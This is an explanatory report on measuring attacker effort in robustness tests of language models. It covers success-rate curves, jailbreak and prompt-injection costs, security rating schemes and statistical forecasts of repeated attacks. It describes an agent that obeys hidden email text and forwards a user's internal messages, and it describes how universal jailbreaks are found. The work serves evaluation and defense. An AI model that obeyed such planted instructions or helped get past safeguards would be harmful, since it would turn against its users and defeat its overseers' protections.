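# Measuring attacker effort in AI robustness tests, and whether the results predict real attacks

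## What attacker effort is and why success rates depend on it

In a robustness test, testers attack an AI system and count how often the attack works. Developers, government institutes and outside researchers run such tests on language models, mostly to learn whether somebody could get a model's help with a weapon or a cyberattack, or turn a model against the person using it. They usually report an attack success rate, which is the share of harmful requests or attack goals on which an attack works at a given level of effort. Published rates often omit the level of effort, which makes them hard to interpret.

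*Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two models that are each asked to write a defamatory article about a public figure. One complies at once, and the other refuses nine times and complies on the tenth attempt. In a test that allows ten attempts, both have an attack success rate of 100%, though the second took ten times as many attempts to break. The paper argues that safety benchmarks mostly establish whether an attack is possible and seldom whether it is feasible on a realistic budget. Older branches of security rate a system by its work factor, the computation or other effort that the best known attack needs, but language-model testing has no settled equivalent.

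### The vocabulary of a robustness test

Safeguards are measures that stop a model giving harmful help. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes the common ones: training a model to refuse malicious requests, monitoring that catches harmful output before the user sees it, and banning malicious users. AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* sorts safeguards by function: system safeguards stop people with access to the model from getting harmful help, access safeguards keep those people out, and maintenance safeguards keep the other two working as new attacks appear. A test run from an approved account measures only system safeguards, because the tester never has to replace a banned account.

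A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help its safeguards should block. A universal jailbreak works on most or all harmful requests in a domain, so whoever finds one can reuse it without searching again. Each study sets its own threshold for "most". *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a comparison of commercial models by the research organisation FAR.AI, sets it at 75% of the requests in at least one of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber. AISI looks for jailbreaks that reliably extract forbidden information, with accuracy close to that of a similarly capable model without safeguards. By December 2025 it had found such a jailbreak in every system it had tested.

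A jailbreaker is a user working against the developer's rules, whereas prompt injection targets the user. An outsider plants text in material that will be read by an AI agent, a model that can take actions such as sending email or running code, so that the agent acts against its own user. Anthropic gives an example in the system card (the document of test results it publishes with a model) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (2026). An email contains hidden text ordering the agent to forward a month of internal messages, and when the user asks for a summary of the inbox, the agent forwards them. The sender can send the same email to a thousand inboxes, so the effort per victim may be tiny even if it took a long time to find text that works.

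A red team is a group of people employed or rewarded to attack a system to find and measure its weaknesses. The judge is the program or person that decides whether an attempt succeeded. Automated judges err in both directions. The one that Timm and colleagues used counted 2.3% of failed attempts as successes and missed 23.6% of real jailbreaks, when checked against human labels on 600 responses.

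Judging errors matter more as effort grows, because each additional response is another chance for the judge to mistake a failure for a success. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2-7B, an old open model, 100 times each without a jailbreak. A judge that only looked for refusal phrases found at least one success for every request, while a stricter judge, which scored how specific and convincing an answer was, found at least one for half of them.

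### What an attacker spends

Attacker effort is the resources an attacker uses, which take several forms that can't be neatly converted into one another. Queries, or calls to the target model, are the easiest to count, but the total depends on which ones are included. *AdversariaLLM* (2025), a software toolbox for robustness research, separates the resources used to find an attack from those used to sample harmful outputs with it, because some methods need very little search and a lot of sampling, and others the reverse. Steps are not a stable unit either, because a single step can include many queries. According to *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), one widely used automated attack runs for 500 steps with 512 queries in each. That is 256,000 queries for a single short string of text.

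Researchers can compare such different methods by the computing power they use, usually counted in floating-point operations (single arithmetic calculations). Ehghaghi and colleagues tried three attacks on a model without safety training, and all three reached a 100% success rate within ten steps. But the least efficient attack needed 6.4 times as much computation as the most efficient to reach a 50% success rate.

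The time a human attacker spends is closer to what most people mean by effort. AISI timed its own experts as they developed universal jailbreaks for biological misuse against two leading systems released six months apart. One jailbreak took 10 minutes and the other took over 7 hours. The faster one reused a publicly known weakness, while the slower one required a new attack. AISI expects that a beginner would have needed far longer, so a figure in hours means little without the attacker's skill level.

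Expertise includes two separate things, skill at attacking models and knowledge of the harmful domain. A "novice" in misuse research normally lacks the domain knowledge but may be a very practised jailbreaker. Timm and colleagues give some idea of how much attacking skill matters. Their program assembled 1,000 random combinations of known techniques and tried them on Grok 4.5, a model from SpaceXAI, and 63 were universal jailbreaks. One experienced red-teamer then specified 500 combinations of the same techniques, of which 385 were universal. The hit rate rose from about 6% to 77% without any new techniques.

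Those were all static attacks, which are fixed in advance. An adaptive attack adjusts to the particular defense or to the target's responses. The FAR.AI team left out adaptive methods because running a new search against a live model for every request and combination would have cost too much. Even the expert's 385 therefore come from an attacker who did not react to refusals.

Access level is what the attacker can see and change. Nasr and colleagues distinguish an attacker who sees only the final text (usually called black-box access), one who also sees the probabilities the model assigns to possible outputs, and one with complete knowledge of the model (white-box access), including its weights, the numbers that training produces. AISI explains that anyone with the weights can remove a model's trained refusals with few resources and run it without monitoring, and that the developer can no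 longer patch it. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about AISI's testing, Davies (2025) said that models with downloadable weights were 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones. Effort also depends on the attacker's goal. Davies put it at 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content.

### Money as a common unit

Queries, computing power and expert time all have prices, so attacker effort can be added up in dollars and compared with what a successful attack would be worth. In July 2026 Timm and colleagues estimated the average cost of finding one universal jailbreak by random search at about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Both figures assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's tools. For attackers without them, the team offers the figures as a way to compare models, not as an estimate of what they would pay.

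The risk of being caught does not appear on such a bill. Menon and Cheng (2026), in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, point out that every further call to the target gives its operator another opportunity to notice the attack and intervene. They propose discounting late successes. A failed attack on request $i$ scores zero, and a successful one scores

$$Z_i = 1 - c\left(\frac{K_i}{N}\right)^2,$$

where $K_i$ is the number of calls after the first, $N$ is the largest number allowed and $c$ sets the penalty. The average over all requests is the discounted success rate. With $c = 0.2$, one automated attack on the open model Vicuna-7B dropped from 54% to about 45%. The reasoning is sound, but the size of the discount is a convention. An attack that uses up its entire allowance keeps 80% of the credit, and no data on how often operators really detect attackers stand behind that figure.

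Scarce skill is also hard to measure in money. A company can hire a specialist red-teamer at the going rate, but a person planning a chemical attack probably cannot, however much money they have. Patience is hard to price too. A hobbyist with free evenings can spend hours at no charge that a consultancy would bill at a high rate, while a campaign spread over months may cost few dollars and still take more patience than most would-be attackers have.

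### The effort curve

An effort curve gives the attack success rate at each level of attacker effort, and any single published rate is one point on it. With queries as the unit and $n$ goals, the standard measure in Nguyen and colleagues amounts to

$$\mathrm{ASR}(K) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\big[\text{the judge accepts at least one of the first } K \text{ responses to goal } i\big].$$

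For a given attack, the success rate within a budget $K$ cannot fall as $K$ grows, because any success within a smaller budget also counts within a larger one. *Helpful to a Fault* (2026) presents the same information as the time until the first jailbreak within a budget, and applies survival analysis, the statistics of waiting times.

The formula counts goals, and counting attempts instead can give a very different rate. Anthropic reports a test in which an automated attacker had 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios. Without the extra detectors that Anthropic adds in its products, 9.26% of the prompt injection attempts against Claude Fable 5.1 succeeded. But the attacker succeeded at least once in 31 of the 40 scenarios, which is the more relevant number for someone who needs only one success.

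Two models' success-rate curves can also cross, so which model is safer can depend on how much effort the test allows. Ehghaghi and colleagues ran an attack that rewrites its own prompts against a small open model, Qwen3-4B, and a version of it with additional safety training. The ordinary version was more robust at low effort, but the order switched at higher effort. After ten steps, the attack had succeeded on 98% of requests to the ordinary version and 75% of requests to the safety-trained one.

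Comparisons between attacks also depend on how much effort each attack is allowed. *MT-JailBench* (2026) tested conversational attacks with up to 50 interactions and then with at most 10. Under the lower limit, several attacks succeeded much less often, while others were far less affected. *Fair ASR* (2026) observes that using the same datasets and judges does not solve this problem, because many evaluations still run every method at its original search settings.

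An attack success rate can be read directly from a curve only at attempt budgets that were tested. Anthropic reports that, on a benchmark of prompt injections drawn from public competitions, the success rate against Claude Fable 5.1 was 0.1% after one attempt, 0.7% after ten and 1.0% after fifteen. Estimating the rate after a thousand attempts would require an assumption about how the curve continues. The simplest assumption is that each attempt has the same independent chance of success. Nguyen and colleagues illustrate this with a 1% chance per attempt, which becomes roughly 60% after 90 attempts, but they add that adaptive attacks and requests of unequal difficulty need not follow this pattern.

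### Three inferences from a test result

People who consult a robustness test usually want to know something it did not measure. They use the result to infer how the same attack would perform with a larger budget, how other attackers would perform, or whether breaking the safeguard would lead to real harm. Any one of these inferences can be wrong even when the other two are right.

For Claude Opus 4.6, the success rate of a single attack attempt would have been a poor basis for predicting the rate over many attempts. In February 2026, VentureBeat reported Anthropic's figures for prompt injection against that model in a graphical interface. Without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. Assuming a constant 17.8% chance per attempt would have given a prediction of 86% after only ten. Presumably some scenarios were easy to attack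 and others very hard, so the average for a first attempt overstated the chance of success in the scenarios that remained.

Nasr and colleagues give the starkest example of how success rates change with the attacker. They tested two defenses against prompt injection that let through as little as 1% of the static attacks in a standard benchmark. When they searched for attacks adapted to each defense, the success rate rose above 95% for both. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about prompt injection, similarly argued that 6,000 failed attempts are no guarantee that someone with a more sophisticated approach would also fail.

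Tests can also overstate how often real attacks would succeed. The automated attacker that succeeded in 31 of 40 coding scenarios had trained on those same scenarios against earlier Claude models, and Anthropic notes that real attackers typically know less about their target and risk detection with each attempt. AISI therefore advises developers to state which threat actors and assumptions a claim about safeguards covers.

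An attack that a judge counts as breaking a safeguard may not have produced anything harmful, and this is most obvious when the judge is crude. Nguyen and colleagues tested a translation-based attack against three models. It succeeded on 96.0% of requests according to a judge that looked for refusal phrases, but on 2.7% according to a stricter judge. The researchers reviewed 50 final responses from one of the models and found that 31 merely translated the request back into English.

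A better judge removes that kind of mistake, but it helps less when an answer complies fully but is wrong, or when only a specialist could use it. AISI gives a similar warning about its own timings, and Timm and colleagues did not directly assess whether the answers they obtained were accurate. Finding out whether such answers help people requires an uplift trial, which measures how much better people do at a task with a model than with other resources alone.

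## How cryptography and computer security rate attackers

Cryptographers and security engineers were rating attackers for decades before anyone tested a language model. Some of their methods can forecast the resources needed for an attack that nobody has carried out. Others only rank attacks or attackers. The two kinds of method are easy to confuse because both produce numbers.

### Work factor

The work factor is easiest to calculate for a secret key that an attacker can find only by trying possible values one by one. A key of $k$ bits has $2^k$ possible values, so each extra bit doubles the work. On average, the attacker finds the key after trying about half of them. A cryptographer who has timed a computer trying a million keys can therefore work out how long the same computer would take to find any key, even one with too many possible values to try in practice.

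RSA, a widely used encryption method, relies instead on the difficulty of splitting a large number into its two prime factors. The best publicly known attack on numbers of this size is an algorithm called the number field sieve. For a number $N$, its running time grows roughly in proportion to

$$\exp\left(1.923\,(\ln N)^{1/3}(\ln\ln N)^{2/3}\right).$$

The formula leaves out a slowly changing correction, so it is better at comparing similar sizes than at giving an absolute count of operations.

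Even a cruder extrapolation can work well over a short range. Stamm-Wilbrandt used one program on one processor to factor numbers of 79, 100 and 110 digits, which took 70 seconds, 93 minutes and 13.7 hours. Someone who saw only the first two times and assumed that each extra digit multiplies the time by the same amount would have predicted 12.5 hours for the third.

How many hours an attack takes depends partly on the machine running it. Paderborn University's *cuda-mpqs*, a factoring program for graphics chips, factored a 100-digit number in 40 minutes on a small low-power board and in 51 seconds on a data-center chip. Cryptographers therefore prefer to count operations first and then convert them into time or money.

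A factoring record set in September 2026 shows what such a forecast covers. Eric Lu factored an 862-bit number on 3 September, according to *50286...78379 (130-digits)* (Gudipati, 2026), an entry in a database of prime numbers. The previous record, set in February 2020, was 829 bits. By the formula, factoring an 862-bit number takes about 2.6 times as much computation as factoring an 829-bit one. A 1,024-bit key, once a standard size, would take nearly 80 times as much as the 862-bit number. Cook, in *New RSA number factored*, puts the 862-bit number's security level at 74 bits, which means that factoring it is about as hard as searching for a 74-bit key.

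The formula compares only amounts of computation. Nobody could have used it to predict that the 829-bit record would stand for six and a half years, because that also depended on programming labor, spare hardware and someone's decision to try.

A better algorithm can make a forecast of attacker effort wrong. The factoring record in April 1994 was a 129-digit number, which a team had factored with an older method, the quadratic sieve. The announcement *Factorization of RSA-130* (1996) reported that the number field sieve factored a 130-digit number in a fraction of the computer time spent on the 129-digit one. Extrapolating from the earlier effort would have given a forecast of slightly more work.

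A new attack may lower the work factor but cannot raise it, because the old attack remains available. A published work factor is therefore an upper limit on the effort the best attacker needs. The same is true of any effort figure from a jailbreak test, but jailbreaks have no formula linking one target to the next, so nobody could have calculated the time for AISI's 7-hour jailbreak from the time for its 10-minute one.

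### Attack potential in Common Criteria

There is also no formula for the effort needed to get past a badly designed smart card or login screen. Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying security products, has evaluators score such attacks on a points table. The scheme's evaluation manual, *CEM:2022* (2022), calls the total the "attack potential" that an attack requires. The manual excludes weaknesses in cryptographic algorithms, so its method covers roughly the attacks that work factors don't.

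The evaluator gives points for five factors. Elapsed time runs from the first search for a weakness to the completed attack. Expertise is the attacker's general skill, and inside knowledge of the product is a separate factor. Window of opportunity is the amount of access, or the number of copies of the product, that the attack needs.

| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 0 for up to a day; 1 for a week; 2 for a fortnight; 4 for a month; then 7, 10, 13, 15 and 17 for two to six months; 19 for longer |
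| Expertise | Layman 0; proficient 3; expert 6; experts in several fields 8 |
| Knowledge of the target | Public 0; restricted 3; sensitive 7; critical 11 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited access, or none needed 0; easy 1; moderate 4; difficult 10; too short for the attack: not exploitable |
| Equipment | Standard 0; specialised 4; bespoke 7; several kinds of bespoke 9 |

A total of 0 to 9 points is Basic, 10 to 13 Enhanced-Basic, 14 to 19 Moderate, 20 to 24 High, and 25 or more Beyond High. Developers choose in advance which band of attacker their product should resist. A product meant to resist High attackers fails if an evaluator breaks it with an attack worth 21 points.

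An attack that takes an expert less than a day, with public knowledge, free access and standard equipment, scores 6 points. The expertise adds 6, and the time and the other three factors add 0. A score of 6 is rated Basic, and a product that such an attack breaks fails at every level a developer can claim. AISI's 10-minute and 7-hour jailbreaks would both score 6, assuming that its experts used only public information and ordinary computers, or perhaps 7 if account bans restricted their access. The second jailbreak took more than 40 times as long as the first, but this doesn't affect the score because both took less than a day.

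The manual's own worked example loses information in the same way. A system slows down guessing so that an attacker can try 60 pass numbers an hour. If users pick four digits without repeats or simple sequences, there are 5,026 possibilities, and the attacker needs 42 hours on average. That is a real work factor, and it extends easily to longer numbers: with six digits, the average would be over seven weeks. The manual gives the four-digit attack 1 point. On the same assumptions the six-digit attack would earn 7. The table puts both in the Basic band, though the second takes 30 times as long. (The accompanying text describes a score of 1 as below Basic, which contradicts the table.)

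### Whether the points can be added

Adding points across these factors treats amounts of different things as equivalent. Using an expert instead of a layman adds 6 points, which is between the scores for one and two months of work. Sensitive knowledge of the design adds as many points as bespoke equipment. The manual does not derive these values. It describes them as "not mathematically proven" and allows for adjusting them to particular technologies.

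The sum of the points is not a good measure of an attack's cost in money. The time points do rise almost in proportion to the time spent, at 4 for one month, 7 for two and 10 for three. But an expert's fee depends on how long the job lasts, and the table assigns an expert the same 6 points for an afternoon as for half a year.

Alternatively, the points might be logarithms, so that adding them multiplies the underlying quantities. The cost of expertise would then grow with time, as it should, but every doubling of the time would have to add the same number of points. In fact, going from one week to two adds 1 point, while going from two months to four adds 6. I see no way to read the total as a measurement of effort.

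The total can still serve as a convention that helps different laboratories reach the same verdict. If one attack needs at least as much of every factor as another, any sensible set of points will rank it as at least as hard. The order becomes arbitrary when one attack needs more of one factor but less of another. An expert's afternoon scores 6 and a layman's two months score 7, so adding two points to the expert's score would reverse their order. Common Criteria recognises that expertise or equipment can replace time, and tells evaluators to use the combination with the lower total.

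Scores can also drop without any change to the product. Once an expert turns an attack into a tool and gives it away, a layman can run it, and the 6 points for expertise become 0. Publishing a universal jailbreak has a similar effect.

### RAND's five classes of attacker

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the US research organisation RAND, rates attackers instead of attacks. It sorts hacking operations into five "operational capacity" classes, OC1 to OC5, to help AI companies decide whom they need to defend against. The report covers attempts to steal a model's weights, but not misuse through the model's normal interface, which is what a jailbreak test measures.

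| Class | Staff | Time | Budget | Starting position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1, amateurs | One person with limited professional expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | No infrastructure or access |
| OC2, opportunistic professionals | One broadly capable person | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure |
| OC3, crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major infrastructure, or an insider's access |
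| OC4, leading state groups | 100 people from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state resources |
| OC5, top-priority state operations | 1,000 people, years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure built over decades |

Each class includes the capacities of all the classes below it. RAND describes this single scale as a simplification, and real attackers don't always fit it. Insiders share OC3 with crime syndicates because defending against either takes a comparable investment, although an insider may have little money and extensive access. A skilled jailbreaker with one free evening is equally hard to classify. FAR.AI's price estimates for universal jailbreaks are well within an OC1 budget, but they apply only to someone who already has FAR.AI's tools.

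The budgets also understate what a state can do. A state that has already developed a way into a common browser can reuse it at little extra cost, so the price of developing it from scratch is a poor guide to whether the state will use it. RAND uses this as an argument against estimating security from the cost of an attack.

To connect the classes to actual attacks, RAND asked experts to rate, from 1 to 5, how feasible each of 38 methods was for each class. The scores roughly represent the likelihood that one operation would succeed against an average technology company with basic security. Because some experts gave ranges or comments instead of numbers, RAND settled on a "center of mass" of opinion rather than a strict average. Experts agreed more about OC1 to OC3 than about the two state classes, whose operations often stay secret.

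Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, applied the same five classes to the theft of research ideas. They collected yes-or-no judgments of feasibility from experts and converted the totals to a five-point scale. A middling score may therefore mean that the experts disagreed, rather than that the attack works half the time. The experts considered several methods feasible even for OC1, including exploiting exposed passwords and badly configured systems. Knowing the attacker's class helps very little for those methods, because success depends mainly on the defender's mistakes.

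### Effort in the place of time

Reliability engineers treat the time until a machine breaks down as a random quantity, estimate its distribution from data, and use that to predict how often similar machines will fail. In *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security*, Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues (1993) proposed doing the same for security, using attacker effort instead of time.

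Time alone would not work as a measure, because a vulnerable system can run for years without a breach if nobody attacks it. An attacker may also spend months studying a copy of the system elsewhere, or succeed almost instantly by offering a bribe. The paper's notion of effort covers money, elapsed time, and the attacker's experience and ability, but the paper gives no method for combining them.

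Let $E$ be the effort that the next breach takes. The security function is the probability that the system survives an effort of $e$:

$$R(e) = P(E > e).$$

The probability of a breach by that point is $1 - R(e)$. If every success in a robustness test counts as a breach, an effort curve is an estimate of this quantity. The hazard rate,

$$h(e) = \frac{f(e)}{R(e)},$$

where $f$ is the probability density of $E$, gives the chance of a breach per unit of further effort when everything so far has failed.

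If the hazard rate is a constant $\lambda$, the security function $R(e)$ is $\exp(-\lambda e)$ and the mean effort to a breach is $1/\lambda$. The success rate at one budget would then determine the success rate at every other budget. Littlewood and colleagues gave reasons why the hazard rate might not be constant. Attackers probably try their best ideas first, which makes the rate fall as effort grows, but they also learn from their failures, which makes it rise. These effects might roughly cancel out, but the researchers regarded that as a question for experiments. Unlimited effort also may not always succeed, so $R(e)$ might level off above zero.

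In the simplest model, if attackers are independent and share the same constant hazard, only their total effort matters, so a thousand people working for an hour are as dangerous as one person working for a thousand hours. Littlewood and colleagues doubted this. It seems especially unlikely in jailbreaking, since a thousand beginners may all try the same published tricks, while a specialist with a thousand hours has time to develop something new.

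Estimating the chance of a breach next year requires knowing both the security function and how much effort attackers will put in during that year. The paper deliberately leaves out the second because it depends on the application and its surroundings and is hard to observe. Robustness tests similarly can measure how a model responds to effort, but not how much effort people will direct at it.

Littlewood and colleagues concluded that they were far from able to quantify the security of particular systems. They suggested starting with modestly secure systems, where researchers could observe enough breaches to learn from. *Towards operational measures of computer security* (Olovsson, Jonsson and colleagues, 1995) followed up with two experiments on measuring effort and reward.

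### Predicting and ranking

Suppose a tester knows that one expert found a universal jailbreak in seven hours, and wants to know how often equally skilled people would succeed if each had seventy. The tester can't calculate a work factor, because there is no known algorithm whose steps could be counted. Under Common Criteria, the longer attack earns one or two more points but is still rated Basic. On RAND's scale, both attacks belong near the bottom, because each involves a lone specialist working for no more than a couple of weeks. These rankings may be enough to decide which defenses to buy first, but neither includes a success rate.

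The reliability approach gives a success rate if the tester assumes a constant hazard, but a single timing is weak evidence for that rate. If one expert takes seven hours, the 95% confidence interval for mean effort runs from about 2 to 277 hours. The chance of success within seventy hours could therefore be anywhere from 22% to nearly 100%. Testers would need timings from many more experts, including those who gave up, to narrow that range. The same data could show whether the hazard is constant.

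## Mathematical models of repeated attempts

The simplest model of repeated attempts is a constant hazard counted in attempts. Each attempt succeeds with the same probability $p$, whatever happened before, so an attacker fails $N$ times in a row with probability

$$(1-p)^N.$$

If $p$ is 0.1, a single attempt fails 90% of the time, ten attempts all fail 35% of the time, and 91 attempts all fail about 0.007% of the time. Each extra attempt multiplies the chance that every attempt fails by the same factor, 0.9, a pattern called exponential decay.

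Measured success rates usually rise much more slowly at large budgets than the model predicts. The attempts may be independent, as in the model, but some requests are harder than others.

### Requests of unequal difficulty

Suppose that each request has its own fixed chance of success per attempt, and let $g(p)$ be the density of those chances across all the requests in a test. The expected share of requests still unbroken after $N$ attempts at each is the average of $(1-p)^N$:

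$$F(N) = \int_0^1 (1-p)^N g(p)\,dp.$$

Statisticians often use a Beta distribution for $g$. It covers the range from 0 to 1, takes many shapes and makes the integral easy. Two positive numbers, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, set its shape, and its mean is $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$. The density is

$$g(p) = \frac{p^{\alpha-1}(1-p)^{\beta-1}}{B(\alpha,\beta)},$$

where the Beta function $B(\alpha,\beta)$ is the constant that makes the total probability 1. Multiplying this density by $(1-p)^N$ only raises the exponent of $(1-p)$ by $N$, so the integral is another Beta function:

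$$F(N) = \frac{B(\alpha,\beta+N)}{B(\alpha,\beta)} = \frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}\cdot\frac{\Gamma(\beta+N)}{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta+N)} \approx \frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}\,N^{-\alpha}.$$

Here $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. The last step holds for large $N$ because the ratio of the two gamma functions containing $N$ approaches $N^{-\alpha}$. The share of unbroken requests therefore falls as a power of the number of attempts, far more slowly than exponential decay.

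A Beta distribution with $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=9$ has a mean of 0.1, the same as the fixed chance above, and the formula simplifies to $F(N) = 9/(9+N)$. A first attempt still fails 90% of the time, but after 91 attempts 9% of requests remain unbroken, compared with 0.007% at the fixed chance. Reaching a 99% success rate takes 891 attempts with the Beta distribution and 44 at the fixed chance.

After $N$ failures, the next attempt succeeds with probability $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta+N)$. In the example, this probability falls from 10% on the first attempt to about 1% after 91 failures. Littlewood and colleagues thought the hazard might fall because attackers try their best ideas first. In this model, no request gets harder and no attacker runs out of ideas, but the hazard still falls because the easy requests tend to succeed early and drop out, leaving the harder ones.

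If an attacker instead moves to a new random request after every failure, every attempt has the same overall chance of success, 0.1, and the probability of getting nothing in 91 attempts is again 0.00007. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) derive both cases in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*. The chance of success rises more slowly with repeated attempts for someone who wants one particular answer, while the faster rise from switching requests is relevant to a developer who worries about any user getting any harmful answer.

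The mixture also offers a more plausible interpretation of the prompt injection figures for Claude Opus 4.6, where the success rate was 17.8% for one attempt and 78.6% by the 200th. A Beta distribution with $\alpha$ near 0.29 and $\beta$ near 1.35 reproduces both numbers and predicts a rate of about 50% after ten attempts, compared with 86% under a constant chance of success per attempt. The good fit is not evidence that the model is right, because it has two adjustable parameters and there are only two data points.

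### Why the average follows a power law

Distributions other than the Beta can also produce this result. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) worked out what any distribution must look like to do so. Earlier experiments on mathematics problems and on jailbreaks had found that the negative logarithm of the average success rate fell as a power of the number of attempts. The team found this puzzling because, when they plotted individual problems and requests, each one showed exponential decay, as the simple model predicts.

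Their answer concerns the requests with tiny chances of success. Write $\mathrm{ASR}(N)$ for the average success rate after $N$ attempts per request. If the density of $p$ close to zero behaves like $C p^{b-1}$, then for large $N$

$$-\log \mathrm{ASR}(N) \approx C\,\Gamma(b)\,N^{-b}.$$

They also proved the converse, under mild conditions: a power law with exponent $b$ requires a density of that form near zero. (When the success rate is close to 1, its negative logarithm is almost equal to the share of unbroken requests, so the result agrees with the Beta formula, with $b=\alpha$.)

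After $N$ attempts on each request, an attacker has probably broken every request whose chance of success per attempt is well above $1/N$. The unbroken requests are mostly those with chances below about $1/N$, and with this density their share of all requests is proportional to $N^{-b}$. Each request's probability of remaining unbroken still falls exponentially with $N$, but the overall share falls more slowly because there are always harder requests left.

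The power law lasts only as long as there are requests with ever-smaller chances of success. If every request had at least a 1% chance per attempt, the average failure rate would eventually fall exponentially, however much the chances differed above that level. Schaeffer and colleagues used this to explain why, in the jailbreak data, the attack's failure rate on Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta, fell faster than any power law. The attack succeeded on every request within the budget, so there was no tail of nearly unbreakable ones.

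Schaeffer and colleagues list fitted exponents for six other models, ranging from 0.256 for Gemini 1.5 Pro to 0.492 for GPT-4o mini. Halving the negative log success rate takes about 15 times as many attempts at the lowest exponent and about four times as many at the highest.

The exponent depends as much on the list of requests as on the model. Schaeffer and colleagues suspect that benchmark designers help create the pattern by choosing problems with a spread of difficulty, and that researchers pay more attention to data that show a neat law. There is no reason to expect a real attacker's requests to have the same distribution of difficulty as a benchmark's.

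### Forecasts from Best-of-N jailbreaking

The jailbreak data came from *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024). The attack sends random variations of a request until the model gives a harmful answer or the attack reaches a set number of attempts. The researchers tested it on 159 requests from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful test requests, with up to 10,000 variations of each. It succeeded on 89% of requests to GPT-4o, 78% to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 50% to Gemini 1.5 Pro. When they sent each request to Claude 3.5 Sonnet once, without variation, 0.6% succeeded.

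These models are long out of date, so the percentages are mainly of historical interest. The experiment still matters because it tested a forecast. Hughes and colleagues fitted the curve

$$-\log \mathrm{ASR}(N) = aN^{-b}$$

to the first 1,000 attempts and extrapolated to 10,000. For text, the forecasts missed the observed success rate by 4.4 percentage points on average. Extrapolating to 7,200 attempts, they missed by 6.3 points for requests in images and 2.5 points for spoken requests. Where the final success rate was high, the forecasts were consistently too low, which is the more dangerous direction for a developer.

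Hughes and colleagues also found direct evidence that requests differ in difficulty. They ranked the requests by how many attempts each one needed and compared the rankings across models. Most rank correlations were between 0.6 and 0.8, so a request that was hard to get past one model tended to be hard to get past another. The correlations dropped to between 0.3 and 0.5 for a model with a different kind of defense, so its developers could not have relied on a ranking from other models.

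*Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) describes several statistical problems with fitting a straight line to a curve on logarithmic axes. The points on the curve all come from the same attempts, so they are not independent, and some are much noisier than others. The data may not follow a power law. Even if they do, the law holds only at large budgets, and a line fitted to small budgets can have the wrong slope.

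They proposed estimating the distribution of difficulty first and calculating the curve from it. For each request, the tester records the number of successes and attempts. The tester then fits a beta-binomial model, in which each count is a noisy measure of the request's true chance of success, by finding the $\alpha$ and $\beta$ that make all the counts together most likely. Testers can also spend more attempts on the requests that have gone longest without a success, since these determine the curve at large budgets. Against a reference of 10,000 samples per problem, the new estimates were at least as accurate as the older ones at every budget they tested.

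### From a hundred attempts to a thousand

Feng and colleagues applied the same statistics to jailbreaks in early 2026. They combined three automated attacks, two target models (GPT-4.1-mini and Llama-3.1-8B) and two automated judges, giving twelve test settings. In each setting, they made 10,000 attempts at each of the 159 HarmBench requests. They then randomly sampled 100 attempts per request and used only these to predict the success rate after 1,000 attempts.

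Their best estimator takes the measured share of unbroken requests after $n$ attempts and extends it with the fitted $\alpha$:

$$F(N) \approx F(n)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{\alpha}.$$

The average error was 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method that treated each request's observed success rate as its true one. The simpler method fails because it gives a request with no successes in 100 attempts a chance of exactly zero, which implies that further attempts would never succeed.

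The new estimator's largest error was about 6 percentage points, when it forecast 82.5% and the measured rate was 88.6%. Nine of the twelve forecasts were too low. The Beta distribution passed a statistical test of fit in nine settings, though not the same nine, and the forecasts were still fairly good in the other three. When testers could make only a small number of attempts, spreading them over more requests also improved the forecasts. With 800 attempts in total, ten at each of 80 requests gave better forecasts than 20 at each of 40.

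The fitted values show how one attack can overtake another. Against GPT-4.1-mini, with the same judge, one attack had an $\alpha$ of 0.16 and an average chance of 27% per attempt. A second had an $\alpha$ of 0.37 but an average chance of only 15%. After 1,000 attempts the first had succeeded on 75% of the requests and the second on 93%. By the formula, halving the number of unbroken requests takes about 76 times as many attempts for the first attack and 6.5 times as many for the second. (The paper describes a small $\alpha$ as a sign of rapidly growing risk, which contradicts its own formula.)

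### Budget@τ

The same equation can run backwards. Feng and colleagues define Budget@$\tau$ as the predicted number of attempts per request that an attacker needs to reach a success rate of $\tau$:

$$N_\tau \approx n\left(\frac{F(n)}{1-\tau}\right)^{1/\alpha}.$$

This is the closest thing in the jailbreak literature to a work factor, because it is expressed in units of effort. It also shares the work factor's main limitation, which is that a better attack can make it irrelevant.

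Feng and colleagues used 200 attempts per request to predict how many attempts would be needed to reach a 95% success rate. In their three published checks, the predictions were 466, 382 and 197 attempts, and the measured numbers were 484, 320 and 223. The errors of 4% to 19% are small, but the checks only covered totals within two and a half times the number of attempts already made.

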